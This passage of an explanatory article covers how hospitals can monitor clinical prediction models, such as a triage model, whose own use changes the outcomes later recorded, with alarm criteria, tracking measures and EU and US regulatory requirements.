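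Their version of CUSUM re-estimates the expected outcomes as patients arrive, using only earlier patients, and adjusts the control limit as the mix of patients changes. It can keep false alarms rare even if some kinds of patient always get treatment, but it cannot detect a change in those patients' risk. A department that fast-tracks everyone with the sign would therefore get no alarm if the risk of patients with the sign changed. Their simulations also examined how too much trust in a model can delay detection. They warn against using the same patients' outcomes both to update a model and to monitor it, because this can create misleading associations.

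The researchers tried the method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the calculator that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This shows the method can detect a change in real records, though the true date and cause of such a change are unknown, unlike in a simulation.

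#### Choosing what should trigger an alarm

A later paper by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, asks what a hospital should try to detect in the first place. Its example is a readmission model that helps clinicians decide whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The paper compares three criteria, each of which refers to outcomes under a stated treatment:

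| The alarm sounds if | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model's "high risk" or "low risk" labels are right less often than a set standard | Easy to explain | Problems in a small group can disappear in the average |
| The same happens within any group chosen in advance | Can reveal unequal performance | Needs more data, and checking many groups raises the chance of a false alarm |
| Predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient | Most sensitive | An alarm may reflect a tiny group, or a model that was never well calibrated |

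For predictions below 50%, the third criterion sounds an alarm if the true risk exceeds the prediction by more than a chosen tolerance. The invented department's model predicts 30% for patients with the sign, and their true risk of waiting is 36%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would rightly sound. An analyst who used the recorded rate of 5% would see no problem, because the model would appear to overestimate the risk.

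The hospital can estimate these quantities either from ordinary records, which requires assumptions about why patients got treatment, or from patients whose treatment it chose at random. Feng and colleagues simulated all three criteria with both kinds of data and concluded that the choice substantially affects how a monitoring system performs. They also list ways a model could distort the data besides changing treatment. For example, clinicians might consult it only for difficult cases, or readmit emergency patients partly because it had once rated them as high risk.

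### What a triage department should track

No single measure can distinguish a successful model from a failing one, so a department needs several.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations in each priority group | Harm to people in the ordinary queue: a rise from 6% to 7% in the invented department would mean 80 more cases | Sicker arrivals have the same effect |
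| Waiting times of low-ranked patients, including the longest | Growing delay, before enough patients deteriorate to show it | A longer wait with regular checks may be safer than a shorter one without them |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Problems that staff notice first | A fall in overrides may mean that staff have stopped questioning the model |
| Outcomes of held-out patients or patients given random priority | Changes in the risk of waiting | Small groups miss moderate changes |

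The last measure is the most informative about drift, but it is slow. If 200 patients with the sign are randomly assigned to wait, a fall in their risk from 36% to 30% could go unnoticed. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals pool their monitoring, because a small hospital's figures vary too much from month to month to separate drift from noise. For models that guide individual care, they suggest keeping some monitoring local, because a national average can hide a problem at one site. They also want hospitals to check whether accuracy declines faster for some demographic groups than for others.

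Staff reports deserve attention even when the statistics look normal. Davis and colleagues note that users may notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects it, and may also notice that a tool has stopped being useful although its accuracy has not changed. The chosen outcome can also improve while patients are harmed. Liley and colleagues give the example of people with mild asthma, who would have a lower risk of emergency admission if they took steroid tablets for years, but could suffer serious long-term side effects.

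### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems after they go on the market. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a hospital planning a launch should check the date in the current amended text.

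Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The clause fits triage imperfectly. Developers retrain many hospital models every year or two rather than continuously, and it is debatable whether "continues to learn" covers a fixed model that they replace with a retrained one. The clause also concerns biased outputs, but the invented department's first model ranked patients correctly, and the department's records became misleading because the fast track worked. The clause does not prescribe a method, such as holding patients out or logging treatments.

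In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree some future changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits regular retraining, but manufacturers must work out for themselves how to handle outcomes that an earlier version prevented. If a plan required only that each new version match the old one's AUC on recent records, the invented department's reversed model would pass. Several FDA scientists know this problem well, having co-written both of Feng's monitoring papers.

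The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, published in 2024, covers the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, which helps readers recognise masked outcomes in the training data. As Balcarcel and colleagues noted, it does not cover how the model's own predictions might change later outcomes. It also applies only to what researchers publish, so a hospital can follow it fully and never monitor the model after launch. The SPARRA team followed an earlier version of the checklist and described the feedback from version 3 on its own initiative.

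Balcarcel and colleagues argue that approval before launch is not enough for models that change over time, because traditional regulation assumes a fixed product. They want future rules to include real-time audits, monitoring after launch and periodic recalibration. A recalibration requirement would need careful wording, because fitting predictions to recorded outcomes would repeat the mistake of naive retraining.
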